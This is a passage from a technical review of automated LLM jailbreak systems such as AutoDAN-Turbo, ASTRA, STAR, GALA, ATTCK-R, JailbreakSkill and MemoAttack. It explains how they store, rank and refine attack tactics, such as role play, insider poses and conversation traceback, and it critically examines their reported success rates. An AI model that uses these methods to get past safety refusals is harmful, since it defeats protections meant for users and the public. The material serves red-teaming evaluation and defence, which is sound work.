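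If the tactics also work on other targets, the tester can spread L over all of them, and someone who obtains a finished library avoids L entirely. But a developer who trains a model against the stored tactics can force the attacker to incur much of L again.

### New tactics run out early

L also depends on when the tester stops. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own AutoDAN-Turbo libraries because the original was not fully public. The original schedule of 750 epochs per prompt required too much compute for them, and even half of it would have taken more than seven days on an A100 GPU. They stopped at 300 epochs as a compromise, having found that the discovery of tactics begins to level off by then. If queries grow in proportion to epochs, stopping at 300 cuts L by 60%. The break-even point would then fall from 870 goals to about 350, if the smaller library works equally well.

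An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that discovery levels off because the attacker runs out of ideas, not because the target has few weaknesses left to find. After AutoDAN-Turbo had gone 3,000 iterations without a new tactic, they added seven from published research. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the success rate rose from 34.3% to 39.4% against Llama 2 7B and from 88.5% to 93.4% against GPT-4 Turbo. The library grew by 13 and 14 entries respectively, including the seven added, so the attacker had also found new tactics with their help. Adding the same seven to an empty library at the start raised the success rates by only about two points.

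A full library may also contain less variety than its size suggests. In a run described in *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent improved a set of attack templates against GPT-4.1 over 30 cycles. The success rate rose from 30% to a peak of 67–75%, but the diversity of the prompts stayed at about 0.40 however many templates the agent added. About eight templates were active, and the model that turned them into prompts produced similar text from all of them.

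### ASTRA: keeping the failures

AutoDAN-Turbo learns only from attempts that improve the score, and discards the rest. ASTRA, by a different team, keeps both. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, sort every attempt into one of three libraries according to its score out of 10:

- Effective, for a score of 10. The entry explains why the attempt worked and how to use the tactic again.
- Promising, for scores above 5 but below 10. The entry includes advice on what to improve.
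- Ineffective, for scores of 5 or less. The entry explains the failure and how to avoid it.

For each new prompt, ASTRA retrieves the three closest entries from each library. It compares goals instead of replies, so it can use a tactic on the first attempt at a new goal. However, it may not retrieve a tactic discovered on one subject when the new goal is about another, even if the target refuses both for the same reason.

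ASTRA has no separate training stage. Its library starts empty and fills up during a single pass through HarmBench, with ten queries per goal, so each goal is new when ASTRA reaches it. This is a fairer test than scoring a system on goals it has practised, and it counts the queries used to build the library. ASTRA succeeded on 80.6% of goals, averaged over eight models, compared with 34.6% for TAP and 30.7% for PAIR with the same number of queries. Its success rate was 36.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant of the eight. In a separate test on GPT-5.1, ASTRA succeeded on 92.0% of goals and PAIR on 12.5%.

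In the preprint of the same paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also ran the control that AutoDAN-Turbo lacked. They removed one part of the system at a time and averaged the results over five models:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.9% |
| Without the Promising library | 65.3% |
| Without the Ineffective library | 65.4% |
| Without the Effective library | 58.6% |
| Without any retrieval | 48.5% |

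Remembering failures added 6.5 points, but some of that gain probably came from refining prompts for the current goal. ASTRA stores each entry under its goal and updates the libraries after every attempt, so from the second attempt on, the closest matches in the Ineffective library are likely to be recent failures on the same goal. Entries retrieved from the Effective library always come from other goals, because a success ends the search. The 13.3 points lost without that library are therefore the clearest measure of what ASTRA learned from earlier goals.

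Recording a failure can also mislead the attacker, because one badly worded prompt may steer it away from a sound tactic. In the examples Liu, Chen and colleagues print, an academic framing appears under slightly different names in both the Promising and the Ineffective libraries.

ASTRA makes about 5 queries to the target per success, compared with 28 for PAIR. This difference matters most when the developer limits queries or bans suspicious accounts. Each ASTRA attempt takes more tokens, about 10,700 compared with 1,900 for PAIR, because other models have to analyse the reply and update the library. Tokens per success are similar, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues calculate about 31,900 for ASTRA and 34,700 for PAIR, assuming that a failed goal takes no more tokens than a successful one. Counting the full ten queries for each failure gives roughly 51,000 and 54,000.

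### STAR: avoiding the same few tactics

A system that prefers tactics with a good record has fewer chances to discover others. AutoDAN-Turbo's lookup rule has this bias: when a tactic's stored gain is above 5, the attacker uses only that tactic. *STAR*, by a third team (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), calls the result "strategy collapse", in which the attacker keeps returning to a few familiar patterns, such as role play. *CART* (2026), which analyses 49 runs of another adaptive red-teaming system, also warns that an early success can draw the search towards similar tactics. This is a serious fault for a red team, because a high success rate can then reflect one weakness found many times.

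STAR separates inventing tactics from writing prompts, and past success does not influence which tactics it invents. The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model writes 100 starting tactics, with 100 paraphrases of each.
2. For each tactic, STAR finds a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that, when added to the internal activations of a small open model, makes the model describe that tactic.
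3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which the 100 vectors differ.
4. STAR mixes those directions at random to make new vectors, and the small model turns each one into a written tactic.

The formula for a new vector is

v = μ + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

where μ is the average of the original vectors, the cᵢ are the main directions and the wᵢ are random weights. The weights vary more in directions where the original tactics differed more.

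A second model learns to turn these tactics into prompts through reinforcement learning on 150 training goals. The team trained AutoDAN-Turbo on the same goals and compared 500 tactics from each system. The average embedding distance between two tactics was 0.51 for STAR and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The team then tested each system's five best tactics on 100 held-out goals. STAR succeeded on 77% against Llama 2 7B and 89% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 45% and 65%.

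STAR's own tests suggest that its higher success rate comes more from the prompt writer than from the greater variety of tactics. Without reinforcement learning, the success rate against Llama 2 7B fell from 77% to 41%, even with worked examples to imitate. Picking tactics at random instead of using the best five lowered it only to 75%. Increasing the number of starting tactics from 20 to 100 raised the average distance between the new tactics from 0.18 to 0.50, but the success rate stayed between 76% and 79%.

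Variety still matters to a defender, who wants to know about every weakness and not only the easiest one to exploit. Attack success rate can't measure variety, because a goal counts as a success whether the attacker has one working tactic or fifty. Embedding distance is an imperfect substitute, since two tactics can read very differently and exploit the same gap in training. In one experiment, the STAR team used feedback from the target to improve the generated tactics through repeated small changes, and the success rate went up but the variety went down.

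## GALA: both kinds of learning in one agent

AutoDAN-Turbo stores tactics and writes a new prompt after each failure, so it has no separate way to learn that a tactic was sound but badly worded. GALA (Global and Local Learning Agent), published by Chen and colleagues in April 2025, learns tactics and wording separately and keeps a memory for each. It attacks through conversations of up to five turns instead of single prompts. Each conversation is one trial, and in the main experiments the agent gets a second trial at a goal if it judges that the first failed.

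### What GALA keeps and what it drops

GALA starts with six tactics from a taxonomy written by people. What it learns from a trial depends on the outcome.

- After a success, the attacker model reads back through the conversation and looks for new tactics. It stores each one with a name, a definition and example prompts. It also updates a guide that matches kinds of goals, such as requests for code or for private information, to the tactics that suit them. All of this stays available for later goals.
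- After a failure, the model works out how the target's replies fell short and which changes to the prompts might help. GALA uses this advice on wording only for the next trial at the same goal.

The second procedure imitates the chain rule from calculus:

∂Evaluation/∂Prompt = ∂Evaluation/∂Reply ∘ ∂Reply/∂Prompt

GALA computes no actual derivatives. The attacker model first writes a criticism of the reply, then turns that criticism into advice about the prompt.

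Suppose GALA poses as a reader who has finished the novel, and the bookshop assistant refuses because the message contains the word "spoiler". The advice for the second trial is to keep the pose and leave out the word. If that works, GALA can store the pose for the next novel, but it drops the advice about the word and may use it again.

The attacker model itself decides whether a trial succeeded. If it is wrong, GALA may store a tactic from a conversation that failed.

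### Belief state and planning

During a conversation, GALA keeps a belief state, a short structured record that it updates after every reply. The record contains the stage of the conversation, a progress score from 0 to 1, the information obtained so far, the information still missing and the tactics tried. GALA also records whether the last reply was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

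Before each turn, the attacker model combines the belief state with the stored tactics and any advice from an earlier trial at the same goal. It then writes a plan with a tactic, the reason for choosing it, the information to ask for next and, finally, the prompt. The model may use a stored tactic or invent one.

### Should an attacker forget its wording lessons?

Chen and colleagues argue that choosing tactics benefits from patterns shared across goals, while the right wording depends on the particular goal. Long-term memory for wording might therefore do harm, because the agent could overfit to past patterns.

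None of their experiments tests this, because they didn't build a version of GALA that carries its wording advice over to later goals. Their results can show that the advice helps with the next trial at the same goal, but not that it would hurt on other goals. GALA does carry some wording over, because each stored tactic includes example prompts.

Among other systems, *ASPIRE* (2026), which red-teams AI agents, is closest to GALA. It stores guidance on search decisions, such as when to give up on a line of attack, on the grounds that specific attack texts often transfer poorly. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which attacks coding agents, does the opposite. It saves complete records of successful attacks and shows them to the attacker as examples for similar tasks. *SIR* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, contradicts GALA more directly. Its attacker turns failures into general principles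 and shares them across all later tasks.

The closest evidence comes from outside jailbreaking. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a lesson after finishing a task, then added it to the agent's memory. They measured how the lesson changed scores on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons raised scores on the similar tasks but lowered them on those that only looked similar, which supports the worry about keeping what an agent learns from a single case.

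But the broad, loosely stated lessons did more damage than the specific ones. Advice like "pose as an insider" could apply almost anywhere, unlike "leave out the word 'spoiler' when asking this assistant about endings", which has a clear scope. This is awkward for GALA, which keeps broad lessons and discards specific ones. Tang and colleagues also found that they could repair many harmful lessons by narrowing the conditions for using them.

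Their own solution is to test a lesson before storing it, whatever its type. The system applies the lesson temporarily and keeps it only if

G ≥ η, P ≤ δ and D ≤ β

where G is the average gain on tasks the lesson should help with, P is the failure rate on tasks chosen to expose overuse, and D is the average loss on tasks the agent already solved. The other three symbols are thresholds set in advance. An attacker could use the same rule for wording and tactics alike, though each test would cost extra queries to the target.

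### GOAT as the baseline

The strongest system that Chen and colleagues compared with GALA was GOAT, developed at Meta by Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, 2024). GOAT also holds conversations of up to five turns. The instructions to its attacker model describe seven known tactics, which the model can combine freely. At each turn, the model writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy and then the next message. GOAT learns nothing from one goal to the next.

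Pavlova and colleagues reported that GOAT reached an ASR@10 of 97% against Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, with up to ten conversations, or 50 queries, per goal. Chen and colleagues allowed at most two conversations, or ten queries, per goal. They rebuilt GOAT with GALA's six starting tactics and ran both systems on the 100 JailbreakBench goals, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B as the attacker.

| Target | GOAT, ASR | GALA, ASR | GOAT, diversity | GALA, diversity |
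|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The diversity score is the average embedding distance between successful conversations for the same goal, across three runs of each attack. A high score means the attacker achieved the same goal through differently worded conversations. The score doesn't measure how many tactics the attacker knows.

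### The ablation

To find out what each kind of learning contributes, Chen and colleagues switched them on and off, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

| Version of GALA | ASR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Tactic learning only | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Prompt refinement only | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Both, with unlimited retries | 0.91 | 0.23 |

Without learning, GALA had the same ASR as GOAT, so there is no sign that its other features raised the ASR on this target. But they may have increased diversity. GOAT scored 0.19 for diversity and GALA without learning scored 0.22, while adding learning raised GALA's score by only 0.02. Chen and colleagues nevertheless credit the learning module for GALA's higher diversity.

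With unlimited retries, GALA averaged 0.46 retries per goal, or 1.46 conversations and at most 7.3 queries. The 0.91 rate is not directly comparable with the others, because this setting allows more attempts. The ablation doesn't include a version with unlimited retries but no learning, which would have shown how much of the last four points came from the extra attempts.

GALA's self-assessment sometimes rated failed conversations as successes. It could retry each goal until the attacker model rated a conversation successful, so the nine goals it still missed were ones where the final judge rejected that rating. GALA may therefore have been learning tactics from about one failed conversation for every ten real successes.

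### Are the two kinds of learning complementary?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of learning complement each other, because the combination did better than either alone. If each simply added its own three points, we would expect

0.80 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.86

The measured rate was 0.87, so any extra benefit from combining the two kinds of learning amounts to one goal out of 100. "Complementary" could also mean only that they help on different goals. The rates are consistent with that meaning but too uncertain to establish it.

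A sign test measures how uncertain the difference between two versions is. It uses only the goals on which their outcomes differed, and gives the probability that coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven. We can't tell from the published rates how many goals changed in each direction, but we can work out the most favourable case, in which the better version succeeded on every goal that the other did.

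| Comparison | Difference | Most favourable split | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind alone against no learning | 3 goals | 3–0 | 0.25 |
| Both against either kind alone | 4 goals | 4–0 | 0.125 |
| Both against no learning | 7 goals | 7–0 | 0.016 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the seven-goal difference could be significant, and that depends on how many goals learning gained and how many it lost. If it gained nine and lost two, p would be 0.065.

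Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers another way to judge these numbers. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is usually about

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the success rate and N is the number of questions. For a rate of 0.8 on 100 goals, this is 4 percentage points. GALA's three-point gains are then smaller than one standard error, and the seven-point gain is 1.75 standard errors. Two versions of the same attacker probably agree more often than two different models do, so the true error may be smaller. Still, by this rule it would take about 700 goals for a three-point gain to reach two standard errors.

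GALA also learned its tactics on JailbreakBench, the same benchmark Chen and colleagues used to score it. JailbreakBench has ten goals in each of its ten categories, so a guide that matches kinds of goals to tactics has many chances to apply what it learned to similar goals. The ablation doesn't show whether the tactics would work on unrelated goals. However, it could understate the value of a mature library, because GALA started with only six tactics.

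Larger experiments give better evidence that memory across goals helps. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker called MemoAttack on 150 AdvBench goals, none of which were among the 100 used to start its memory. The target was the open model Qwen3.5, and each goal allowed up to 80 attempts. MemoAttack succeeded on 140 goals with its memory and 108 without it. Even if the version without memory succeeded on all ten goals that the complete version missed, there would be 42 goals on which only the complete version succeeded and 10 on which only the other did, giving a p-value of about 0.00001.

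MemoAttack's memory also shares lessons between parallel searches for the same goal, so some of this 21-point difference comes from refinement. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so the test goals are less new than they seem. JailbreakSkill and RedDarwin, two more attackers that build libraries, have since been tested on a larger scale on 2026 models.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) also reports a benefit from combining two memories, in this case for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The system has a long-term tactic library and a second memory that carries over between cases in the same dataset. With either one, it did better than a PAIR-style attacker that remembers only the current case, and removing either from the complete system reduced its success rate. This gives some support for using more than one memory, but the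 second memory lasts beyond a single case, unlike GALA's temporary advice.

### A weaker attacker

Chen and colleagues also replaced the attacker model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reasons less well than Qwen2.5-72B. Against Llama 3.1 8B, GALA's success rate fell from 0.87 to 0.51, and GOAT's from 0.80 to 0.34. GALA lost 36 points, about five times what the two kinds of learning together had added.

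They found two causes. The weaker model often misread the conversation, for example by recording partial compliance as a refusal, which made the belief state less accurate. It also wrote worse prompts. Even with a suitable tactic, its requests tended to be so direct and detailed that the target could recognise the harmful intent. So an attacker can choose the right tactic and still fail because it writes the prompt badly, as GALA's design assumes.

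The experiment doesn't isolate execution, because the new model also chose the tactics, filled the library and decided which trials had succeeded. AutoDAN-Turbo's test with a frozen library isolated execution better, because the tactics stayed the same while the prompt writer changed.

GALA's lead over GOAT grew from 7 points to 17 with the weaker attacker. By Wang's rule, that is more than three standard errors, so it is much firmer than any result in the ablation. It suggests that a weak attacker benefits from GALA's extra structure, but the belief state and the planning step may contribute as much as the learning.

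### ATTCK-R: keeping more and restarting less

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, October 2026) extended GALA's design. Its attacker plans several turns ahead and tracks how cooperative the target seems. It stores a new tactic only if the tactic's embedding is sufficiently different from those already in the library.

The attacker's long-term memory also includes notes on wording from failed conversations, which Chen and colleagues argued against keeping. According to the method description, the system also records patterns behind failures to guide later choices of tactic, but the published algorithm updates the library only after a success. No ablation removes the wording notes, so the argument for forgetting them remains untested here as well.

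The most distinctive change is called adaptive traceback. GALA starts a new conversation after a failed trial, while ATTCK-R goes back to a promising point in the old one. It looks for the turn

t* = argmax ρᵢ, subject to rᵢ ≥ ε

where ρᵢ is the progress score at turn i, rᵢ is the target's cooperativeness and ε is a minimum level of cooperation. In practice a language model makes this choice by reading the conversation. If the bookshop's assistant chatted happily about a novel for four turns and refused at the fifth, the attacker would return to the fourth and try a different next message. This requires control over the conversation history, which some chat products don't allow.

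Rahman and colleagues tested the system on targets with extra safety instructions. On eight open models and the JailbreakBench goals, these instructions reduced the average success rate of their GALA baseline from 0.896 to 0.608. ATTCK-R reached 0.706 and beat the baseline on all eight models. Its lead was smaller against GPT-5.5, at 0.61 versus 0.55 on JailbreakBench and 0.60 versus 0.58 on 400 HarmBench goals. The HarmBench difference is less than one standard error by Wang's rule.

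However, Rahman and colleagues had to rebuild the GALA baseline from the paper because no official code was available, and their version lacks the original's explicit tactic memory and belief state. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether ATTCK-R improves on GALA, but it can still show what happens when an attacker without a library gets one.

In the ablation, adding the tactic library to the baseline increased the success rate the most. Adding traceback gave the highest speed, measured as successful jailbreaks per hour. Replacing the baseline's planning with the new long-range planning raised the success rate from 0.608 to 0.638. Adding the library and traceback together to complete the system raised it another 6.8 points. Rahman and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the library, but because both were added at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

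The judge is another source of uncertainty. ATTCK-R's attacker receives the judge's verdict after every turn and stops at the first severe violation. That verdict is also the final result, so a single false alarm can make an attack count as a success. Rahman and colleagues put the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5%. If that applies to each reply independently, the chance of at least one false severe verdict is about 21% over a typical conversation of 4.5 turns. GALA avoided this problem by not using its final judge during the attack.

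The extra machinery also uses more tokens. ATTCK-R used about 53,200 tokens per conversation, compared with 32,000 for the baseline, and 75,400 per success, compared with 52,600.

As with AutoDAN-Turbo, the discovery of new tactics levelled off quickly. Six of the eight most common tactics in the final libraries had been there from the start. Some of the rarer entries are hardly tactics. One describes fabricating production data to mislead regulators, which is part of a plan for a particular fraud rather than a general way of presenting requests. A tactic library can evidently overfit to individual goals too, at least when, as here, a very small model fills it.

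## JailbreakSkill and RedDarwin: libraries tested at equal query budgets

Each of GALA's two kinds of learning added three goals out of 100, which is too few to distinguish from luck. Wen and colleagues ran a much larger test in August 2026 with JailbreakSkill, an attacker built around a tactic library. They used all 520 AdvBench goals and 400 from HarmBench against eight target models, and gave every attack ten queries per goal. JailbreakSkill doesn't refine prompts in its main stage, so the test comes close to comparing tactic learning alone with refinement alone.

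### Sixteen tactics and a shared record

The library starts with 16 tactics that Wen and colleagues took from research papers, public code and websites. Each tactic is a small file with a name, a note on when to use it and instructions for turning a goal into a prompt. Some files also contain a script that does this. For the others, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, follows the instructions.

For each goal, a planner ranks the tactics and tries the top one. If the judge reports a failure, the planner tries another tactic, and the new prompt doesn't use the target's last reply. The planner stops at the first success or after ten queries. After every attempt, it records the judge's score by tactic and by the goal's risk category, and it uses the same record for all later goals. In the bookshop, this would mean keeping separate notes for crime novels and romances, so posing as someone who has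 finished the book could rank first for one and fifth for the other.

### Choosing the next tactic

If tactics are ranked by their average score, a good tactic that happens to fail on its first two goals would drop to the bottom and might never be tried again. Statisticians call choosing what to try next in this situation a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines but has to pay for every pull.

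JailbreakSkill uses a standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB). It adds a bonus to each tactic's average, and the bonus shrinks as the tactic gets more trials:

UCB = z̄ + β · √(ln N / n)

Here z̄ is the tactic's average score in the risk category, n is the number of times the planner has tried it there, and N is the number of trials of all tactics in that category. The constant β sets the size of the bonus, and Wen and colleagues used 0.45.

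Suppose the planner has made 40 trials in a category, and scores run from 0 to 1. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69.

| Tactic | Average score | Trials | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 0.45 × √(3.69/20) = 0.19 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.45 × √(3.69/4) = 0.43 | 0.83 |

The planner tries B first, although A has the better average, because four trials give little evidence about B. If B kept averaging 0.4 and nothing else in the category changed, A would overtake it after five more trials of B.

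Tactics with no trials in a category rank first, so the formula doesn't fully determine the order until the planner has tried every tactic in the library in that category. The formula also uses the average score instead of the share of successes, so a tactic that often earns a 4 out of 5 can rank high even though only a 5 counts as a success.

### Results with ten queries

These are the average success rates over the eight targets:

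| Attack | AdvBench, ASR@10 | HarmBench, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| TAP | 70.9% | 54.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 33.6% | 29.6% |
| PAIR | 32.7% | 39.7% |

JailbreakSkill led TAP by 13.5 points on HarmBench but by only one point on AdvBench. It did better than both refinement attacks on five of the eight targets there, and lost to at least one of them on the other three:

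| Target, AdvBench goals | JailbreakSkill | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 19.6% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4% | 73.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | 66.5% | 40.6% |

These are all recent models from large American developers. One possible explanation is that the developers had trained them against published tactics, the only kind in JailbreakSkill's starting library, so an attacker needed wording suited to the particular goal. The HarmBench results don't fit this explanation well, because JailbreakSkill had the highest rate on all eight targets there, including 38.5% against TAP's 31.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

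### The value of memory across goals

JailbreakSkill's lead over TAP could come from its record of past results or just from having 16 good tactics. To separate the two, Wen and colleagues calculated what the same tactics would have achieved if tried in random order, using results from a run in which they had tried every tactic once on every goal.

| Order of tactics | AdvBench, ASR@10 | AdvBench, mean queries | HarmBench, ASR@10 | HarmBench, mean queries |
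|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 5.98 | 60.7% | 6.24 |
| Learned (UCB) | 72.0% | 4.14 | 68.1% | 4.63 |

Both rows use the same library, attacker model and query budget, so the difference of about eight points is a fairly clean measure of what the attacker gained by remembering earlier goals. That gain is larger than GALA's combined gain from prompt refinement and tactic learning. The attacker also used over a quarter fewer queries when it had memory.

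Even in random order, the library beat TAP by six points on HarmBench, so a bit more than half of JailbreakSkill's lead there came from memory and the rest from having the tactics.

The gain depends on the budget being smaller than the library. With 16 queries per goal, the planner could try every tactic, so their order would affect only how many queries it used. It's also unclear whether the risk categories matter, because Wen and colleagues did not test using one ranking per target for all categories. That might have worked as well if the same few tactics are best in every category.

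Near-duplicate goals could inflate results like these, because a record from one goal will help with a copy of it. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how similar the goals within each set are. More than 45% of AdvBench goals had a nearly identical counterpart, and at a looser threshold only about 11% were unique, compared with 84% of HarmBench goals. Learned ordering added 8.1 points on AdvBench and 7.4 on HarmBench. The difference should have been much larger if duplicates explained most of the benefit, so most of the gain probably reflects real similarities in how the targets fail.

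### MemoAttack: choosing well from memory

MemoAttack, built by Zhang and colleagues, also keeps statistics on its tactics, but combines them with a tree search that refines prompts. It uses random draws instead of a fixed bonus to choose tactics. For each tactic, it draws a number from a probability distribution that represents the tactic's record so far, then favours the tactics with the highest numbers. A tactic with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high number and another chance. MemoAttack keeps separate distributions for partial progress and final success, because some tactics overcome a refusal without getting a full answer.

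In the test described earlier, MemoAttack succeeded on 93.3% of goals with its memory and 72.0% without it. When it kept its memory but picked tactics at random, it succeeded on 78.7%. Having stored tactics therefore accounted for only about 7 of the 21 points that memory added, and choosing among them accounted for the other 15 or so. JailbreakSkill's random-order test supports the same conclusion.

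Memory also shortened the search. Over a run of 400 goals, the average number of attempts per goal fell from 19.7 in the first 50 to 10.9 in the last 50. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the goals, so a drift towards easier ones is unlikely to explain the drop, but near-duplicate goals in AdvBench may explain part of it.

MemoAttack needed 1,145 attempts to fill its memory before the first test goal. Counting failures, it then averaged 16.6 attempts per goal, compared with 40.7 without memory. The break-even formula used for AutoDAN-Turbo gives

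n = 1,145 / (40.7 − 16.6) ≈ 48 goals

which is far fewer than the several hundred that AutoDAN-Turbo's library would need on most estimates. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the memory from one target helps against another, so a tester might have to pay the starting cost again for each new model.

### Coverage: why weak tactics are worth keeping

The same run that supplied the random-order figures also shows how far the tactics overlap. If Sⱼ is the set of goals on which tactic j succeeds and n is the number of goals, the coverage of the library is

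|S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₁₆| / n

The best single tactic for each target and goal set, chosen after the results were known, covered 54.0% of goals, while all 16 tactics together covered 72.6%. The tactic with the highest average across all tests succeeded on 42.1% of goals, but on none of the AdvBench goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Weak tactics contributed too. Against a typical target, about 11 of the 16 tactics succeeded on at least one HarmBench goal that the other 15 all missed, and about 7 did so on AdvBench. So if a defender blocked only the most successful tactic, the others would still succeed on many goals.

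But the comparison exaggerates how much the tactics complement each other, because the full library had 16 chances at each goal and the best tactic had one. Both the attacker and the targets ran with some randomness, so 16 prompts from the best tactic would have covered more than 54.0% of the goals. If a tactic was the only one to succeed on a single goal out of 400, that could also be luck. A fair test, which Wen and colleagues did not run, would compare one try with each of 16 tactics against 16 tries with the best one.

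Coverage sets a ceiling for the planner. With the two goal sets weighted by size, ten queries reached 62.5% in random order and 70.3% in learned order, while trying all 16 tactics reached 72.6%. Ordering tactics by past results therefore closed roughly three quarters of the gap between ten queries in random order and all 16 tactics.

### How equal were the budgets?

In these tests, equal budgets means equal numbers of calls to the target. This is a sensible control because developers can limit queries and suspend accounts, but it doesn't account for the other resources a method uses or the other advantages it has.

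JailbreakSkill used 3.1 model calls per goal to write its prompts, compared with 7.2 for PAIR, 17.6 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 38.8 for TAP, which also has to prune its tree.

However, the comparison put the other methods at some disadvantage. Wen and colleagues ran PAIR as one long conversation with the attacker, although PAIR's designers had found that many short conversations work better. AutoDAN-Turbo, which has to discover its own tactics, got only two warm-up iterations and three learning iterations, much less training than its designers used. JailbreakSkill started with 16 tactics that other researchers had discovered, and nobody counted the queries used to discover them.

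Other teams have compared the older attacks at equal budgets, with quite different results. The table shows average success rates from JailbreakSkill's tests, Tan and colleagues' tests of JSB, MemoAttack's tests, and *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 attacks. The *Fair ASR* team overlaps with JailbreakSkill's. The targets and judges differ between studies, so only the order within a row is meaningful.

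| Experiment | Budget per goal | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill, AdvBench | 10 | 70.9% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| JailbreakSkill, HarmBench | 10 | 54.6% | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| JSB, AdvBench, five open models | 10 | 72.6% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| Study of 11 attacks, HarmBench | 100 | 70.3% | 61.7% | 60.8% |
| MemoAttack, AdvBench | 80 | 54.9% | 78.2% | not tested |

AutoDAN-Turbo's results range from 37 points behind TAP to 23 points ahead. How each team set up the two attacks probably affects this gap as much as the difference between storing tactics and refining prompts. JailbreakSkill's large lead over AutoDAN-Turbo is therefore weak evidence that its kind of library is better.

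The size of the query budget can also reverse a ranking. He and colleagues found that TAP beat Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request, by 60.5% to 43.5% with five queries on one small open model. With 100 queries, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Averaged over five targets at 100 queries, Best-of-N reached 81.3%, more than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or PAIR, although it doesn't use a model to write its prompts.

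AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate averaged about 91% on two Llama models but only 27% on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. He and colleagues suggest this is because the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language. AutoDAN-Turbo looks up tactics by the wording of the last refusal, so it has no basis for choosing a tactic when all refusals read alike. That is plausible, but it can explain only part of the drop, because TAP and PAIR don't look anything up and also lost about half their success rate on the gpt-oss models.

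### Learning from failures, or just trying again?

In its second stage, JailbreakSkill tries to invent tactics for the goals it has failed on. The stage has four steps.

1. The system groups the failed goals by risk category.
2. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a sample of failures from one category. It decides whether the targets mostly recognised the harmful intent, answered a different question or lacked the context to answer.
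3. The same model revises an existing tactic, combines two, or writes a new one.
4. The system tries the result on the failed goals in that category and adds it to the library if it succeeds on at least one.

Wen and colleagues ran this stage on five of the eight targets. The average success rate rose 17.5 points to 74.2% on AdvBench and 13.4 points to 67.9% on HarmBench. But each failed goal received up to 20 more queries, one for each new tactic, and extra queries would help any attack somewhat.

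Wen and colleagues also ran the other attacks with 30 queries, so we can see how much the extra queries help by comparing each attack's results at 10 and 30 queries on the same five targets. Attacks that succeed less often at 10 queries have more easy goals left, so the fairest measure is the share of the remaining failures that the extra queries turned into successes. For JailbreakSkill on AdvBench, this is (74.2 − 56.7) / (100 − 56.7), or 40%.

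| Attack | AdvBench, 10 to 30 queries | Failures recovered | HarmBench, 10 to 30 queries | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% to 74.2% | 40% | 54.5% to 67.9% | 29% |
| TAP | 62.8% to 75.1% | 33% | 39.8% to 51.1% | 19% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% to 52.5% | 35% | 17.9% to 39.7% | 27% |
| PAIR | 33.2% to 46.5% | 20% | 33.2% to 43.5% | 15% |

JailbreakSkill recovered the largest share in this table by a small margin. A fifth attack in the experiment, which picks from a fixed set of rewriting operations and learns nothing between goals, recovered 28% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. On HarmBench it gained more from its extra queries than JailbreakSkill did, so most of the rise in the second stage could be due to extra tries. With 30 queries, TAP was also slightly ahead of JailbreakSkill on AdvBench and far ahead on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.1% to 51.4%).

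GPT-5.4 is the exception: JailbreakSkill's success rate against it on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no other attack gained more than about 16 points. Extra tries alone can't plausibly explain that rise, so at least one new tactic must have worked on many goals. On HarmBench, the gain against the same model was an ordinary 14 points. Near-duplicates in AdvBench may explain some of the difference.

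The rule for accepting new tactics is also lax, since a single success is enough. In one risk category, 123 goals remained after the first stage against GPT-5.4. A tactic with only a 1% chance of success on each goal would have a 71% chance (1 − 0.99¹²³) of succeeding at least once and entering the library. Later failures would lower its ranking, but its lucky success would already have raised the reported success rate. Retesting each candidate on the goals it appeared to solve would remove most of these cases and take few extra queries.

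### Do the new tactics transfer?

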